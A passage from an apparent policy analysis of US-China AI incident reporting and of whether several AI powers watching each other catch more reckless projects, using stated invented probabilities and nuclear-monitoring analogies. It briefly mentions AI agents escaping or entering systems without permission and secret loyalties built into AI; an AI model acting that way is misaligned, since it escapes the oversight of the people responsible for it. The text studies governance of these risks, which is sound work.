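A direct line between governments could shorten that delay. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing to hold official talks on AI. At their next summit, in Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for reporting incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two published versions, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version uses "AI incidents". Neither version defines an incident. According to the news site Arab48, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government.

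On November 10, Bessent added that the governments would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports his view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents "involving its models". This most naturally means that each government would report accidents with its own country's systems, which would make the channel a form of self-reporting. The public descriptions neither rule out nor provide for using it to raise suspicions about the other side.

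Even reporting their own AI incidents to each other will take the United States and China more preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent entering computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Chan is right, a laboratory that ignored repeated escapes by its AI systems would not have to report them until they caused such harm.

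Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

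It is not publicly known whether either government has used the incident channel. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government that receives an alert might also keep it confidential, which would make the other side more willing to send another. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A government with an informant inside the other country's laboratory will find this harder than one admitting an accident at one of its own companies, because the other side would first ask how it knew.

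## Whether several AI powers are safer than one

Each additional AI power can help catch its rivals' dangerous AI projects, but it also adds a project of its own that could go wrong. Whether more powers make the world safer depends on how good they are at watching each other.

### A model of watchers and projects

Suppose n states develop frontier AI, and each has a chance p of running a reckless project. Any one rival has a chance e of completing the whole detection chain against it, from noticing the project to getting it changed. If rivals succeed or fail independently, a reckless project escapes all n − 1 of them with probability (1 − e)^(n − 1), so

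expected number of uncaught reckless projects = n × p × (1 − e)^(n − 1)

The table uses 0.1 for p and three values for e. All the figures are invented. The lowest value of e, 0.084, is the product of the five invented probabilities used earlier to illustrate the detection chain.

| States developing frontier AI | e = 0.084 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.080 |
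| 3 | 0.25 | 0.147 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.082 | 0.003 |

When e is 0.3, adding a second power makes things worse, and adding a third makes them slightly worse still. The number then falls, but it takes seven powers to get below the figure for one. When e is 0.084, it takes 45.

A second power lowers the number only if e is above one half. More generally, going from n powers to n + 1 helps only if e is above 1 ÷ (n + 1). The world already has two leading AI powers, so adding a multinational project as a third would help only if each rival had a better than one in three chance of catching and correcting a reckless project.

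The model's assumption that a caught project does no harm makes having several AI powers look safer than it is. Seven states start 0.7 reckless projects on average, compared with 0.1 for one state. Each project runs for a while before anyone stops it, which could be long enough for an AI system to escape.

It also leaves out false alarms. Seven powers that all watch each other make 42 pairs of watcher and target. If each watcher wrongly accuses a careful project 5 percent of the time, the expected number of false accusations is about 1.9, compared with 0.09 with two powers. Under a scheme like MAIM, some of those accusations could lead to sabotage.

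### Watching without building

A state doesn't need its own frontier project to watch someone else's. With one developer and six states that only watch, the same model gives

0.1 × 0.7⁶ = 0.012

This is a seventh of the figure for seven developers, because each project has as many watchers but there are a seventh as many projects. States that build nothing might well be worse at watching, but they could be much worse and the figure would still be lower. Six watchers with a 3 percent chance each would give about the same figure as seven developers with a 30 percent chance each.

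Small and non-nuclear states have helped detect nuclear tests for decades. According to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*, 89 countries host the monitoring network's stations and laboratories, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

Sweden, which has no nuclear weapons, has supplied some of the best analysis. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, was so small that people questioned whether it was nuclear. *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea* describes how specialists took a mobile sampler to South Korea within days, collected five air samples near the border and sent them to the Swedish Defense Research Agency in Stockholm. De Geer, who worked at the agency, writes that detections of radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce, soon confirmed that the test was nuclear.

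The network's later results were patchier. It found no xenon after the test of May 2009, and Discover's *The Mystery of the Missing Xenon* reported that some people wondered whether North Korea had faked the explosion, though few scientists believed it. After the test of February 2013, stations in Japan and Russia did not detect xenon until more than seven weeks later. Ringbom, also at the Swedish agency, traced it back to the test using the isotope ratio and a wind model. North Korea kept testing, so this detection work did not help with the last step of the chain.

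Nuclear tests send seismic waves and xenon across borders, but a reckless training run produces no equivalent. A state without frontier AI can still count chips, photograph data centers and test released models, as outsiders already do. METR, which builds no frontier models, learned a good deal about those of four companies, but only because the companies gave it access.

Skill may also fade without practice. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, warned that an agency with only police duties would soon "not know enough to be able to recognize new elements of danger". Its example was uranium enrichment. The American plants were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but the planners pointed out that no law of nature required this, and centrifuges later proved them right. But the United States missed the Soviet move to centrifuges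 despite having enrichment plants of its own, so experience with a technology does not guarantee that a country will recognize a rival's version of it.

A few states without leading AI developers have more influence than their size suggests. Taiwan and South Korea, for example, could notice unusual orders for chips or memory and refuse to fill them. But both rely on the United States for their defense, so they would probably find it easier to expose a Chinese project than an American one.

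States would also need a reason not to build. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This could help keep the lagging state's experts competent, partly addressing the worry that their skills would fade.

### Watchers who fail together

The model assumes that each watcher is independent, but services often rely on the same evidence, as they did with Curveball. The nuclear test monitoring network has the same weakness to some extent. Its stations send their data to a single center in Vienna, which processes them for the member states (CTBTO, 2025). Many governments can therefore reach the same conclusion from one set of measurements.

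Suppose half of all reckless projects are so well hidden that nobody can catch them, and each watcher has a 60 percent chance of catching any of the rest. Each watcher's average chance of catching a reckless project is still 30 percent, but with seven developers, an average of 0.35 reckless projects now go uncaught instead of 0.082. With one developer and six watchers, the figure rises from 0.012 to 0.05. Shared blind spots therefore let more reckless projects go uncaught in both arrangements, but they also remove any benefit from adding developers.

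Watchers may also make less effort when others are watching. In the best-known discussion of this problem, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards at a nuclear plant could make it less secure for three reasons: a single error could disable all the guards, guards could shirk, and extra guards could lead to overconfidence. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these reasons in a simulation. Adding guards did backfire when one error could disable them all, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did not cause failure by itself but left the plant more exposed to such an error.

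Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the result depends heavily on how much guards shirk. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each additional guard instead makes the others 5 percent less effective than they were, a larger force soon becomes almost perfect. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was closer to the truth.

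Nobody has measured how much intelligence services slack off when others are also watching, but the Americans who failed to warn of India's 1974 test had each assumed that gathering hard evidence was someone else's job. If every additional watcher makes the others 5 percent less effective, seven AI developers leave an average of 0.14 reckless projects uncaught, more than a single developer with no watchers would leave. Slacking this mild barely matters among guards, but it matters here because each new developer is another possible source of reckless projects, while a new guard doesn't add another plant to protect.

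Watchers can also be bolder when there are several of them. Bunn thought guards would probably run if they expected to be outgunned, and that a stronger force would be more likely to fight. Governments may likewise find it easier to accuse a powerful state when others join them, as the United States, Britain and France did over Fordow.

### What competition does to the chance of recklessness

So far p has stayed at 0.1 however many states compete. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), p depends on the competition. Each team in the model has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winning team's AI then causes a disaster with a probability equal to the share of precautions the team skipped.

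Suppose that skipping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest, and that each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, two competing teams each take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. A team with no competitors would gain nothing by skipping precautions. Less hostility reduces the danger. If each team thinks a rival's success would be only half as bad as a disaster, two teams take every precaution, though five still have a 60 percent chance of disaster.

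They also found that if the two hostile teams learn exactly how skilled they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close competitor cuts corners to stay in front. This is a problem for anyone relying on rivals to watch each other, because a spy inside a rival's laboratory would report how far it had got as well as how careful it was.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches a milder conclusion by adding luck, so that the faster state doesn't always win. In this model, states relax when they learn they are far apart and cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Two states that know each other's capabilities are still usually safer than two that know only their own, except in a race where a small lead almost guarantees victory. AI may be that kind of race if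 a slightly better system can speed up the work on its successor, so the result is only partly reassuring.

Some rivals add more danger than others. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up, if it is not very capable or hostility is only moderate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can offset the pressure to cut corners. But Rendall and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They also expect racing to increase secrecy, which would lower e as p rose.

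*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a worldwide catastrophe won't hold governments back. Each government expects its rival to go ahead anyway, so it faces the catastrophe whether or not it waits, and the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. This seems too strong if a government thinks that waiting would persuade its rival to wait too, but it explains how leaders could be frightened and still race.

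Exposure could work where that fear fails, because the penalty falls only on the state that gets caught. Finke assumes that reputation would be the great powers' main reason to keep an AI agreement. More watchers make exposure a much stronger deterrent. By the earlier deterrence arithmetic, one watcher with a 30 percent chance of catching a cheat deters cheating only if the penalty is more than 2.3 times the prize. Six such watchers have an 88 percent chance between them, so a penalty of about a seventh of the prize is enough.

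This is probably the best argument that rivals make each other safer, and the formula above leaves it out. It applies only to recklessness that leaders know about, since they can't be deterred from a misalignment they haven't noticed. It also works as well when the six watchers build no AI themselves.

The table shows how each change affects the expected number of uncaught reckless projects, starting from p = 0.1 and e = 0.3.

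| Assumption | Two developers | Seven developers | One developer, six states that only watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.14 | 0.082 | 0.012 |
| Half of reckless projects are invisible to everyone | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.050 |
| Each additional watcher makes the others 5 percent less effective | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.020 |
| Competition between developers raises p to 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
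| Fear of exposure lowers p to 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.041 | 0.006 |

A single developer that nobody watches scores 0.10 throughout. Two developers beat that only in the last row.

### A capable critic or fewer projects to watch

These numbers understate the case for several developers, because the model covers only reckless projects and leaves out what a monopolist might do with its power. Forethought worries that people running a single Western project could build secret loyalties into its systems unnoticed, so that the AI served them and not the public. Rules could require openness, but Forethought points out that a monopolist's checks and balances are easier to abandon because they rest on policy rather than the need to survive competition.

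The Manhattan Project was a weapons program with no outside critic. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that some of its physicists feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The project's own team calculated that this was very unlikely, and hardly anyone outside the project could have checked the work. The Soviet Union, a rival, had agents inside the project but used them to copy the bomb.

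A monopolist could also become too strong for anyone to correct. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI improves fast enough, the first project to match human abilities could become a de facto world government. The states watching it might then see what it was doing but be unable to change it. The figure of 0.012 assumes that six states without frontier AI can still make the developer stop. If they can't, the figure goes back to 0.10.

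The best argument for concentration is that it makes violations much easier to recognize. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that only an international agency should mine uranium or run reactors that could make bomb material. If a country opened its own mine, the mine itself would be a violation, so analysts would not have to judge the country's intentions, which they have often misjudged in the past.

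Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply similar logic to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they would let nobody build superintelligence until it could be done safely. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the agreement and could each verify compliance independently, so the two rivals would still watch each other but would not be allowed to race to superintelligence.

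A clear rule can be hard to enforce. A group of chips just over the limit, for example, would be obvious to anyone who saw it but very hard to find. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does. They also stress that the plan has to cover everyone. If the United States stopped alone, they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

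Merging projects within one country, by contrast, leaves the foreign rival in place. Forethought thinks an American merger could lead China to speed up and to try harder to steal the system. It tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, but the researchers who reached that conclusion put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher has more reason to want fewer projects, even if that concentrates power further.

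Forethought also suggests that a government could preserve outside expertise by requiring the leading developer to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Outsiders could then study systems not far behind the leader's without having to race it, but each buyer would also have a powerful system that it might use recklessly.
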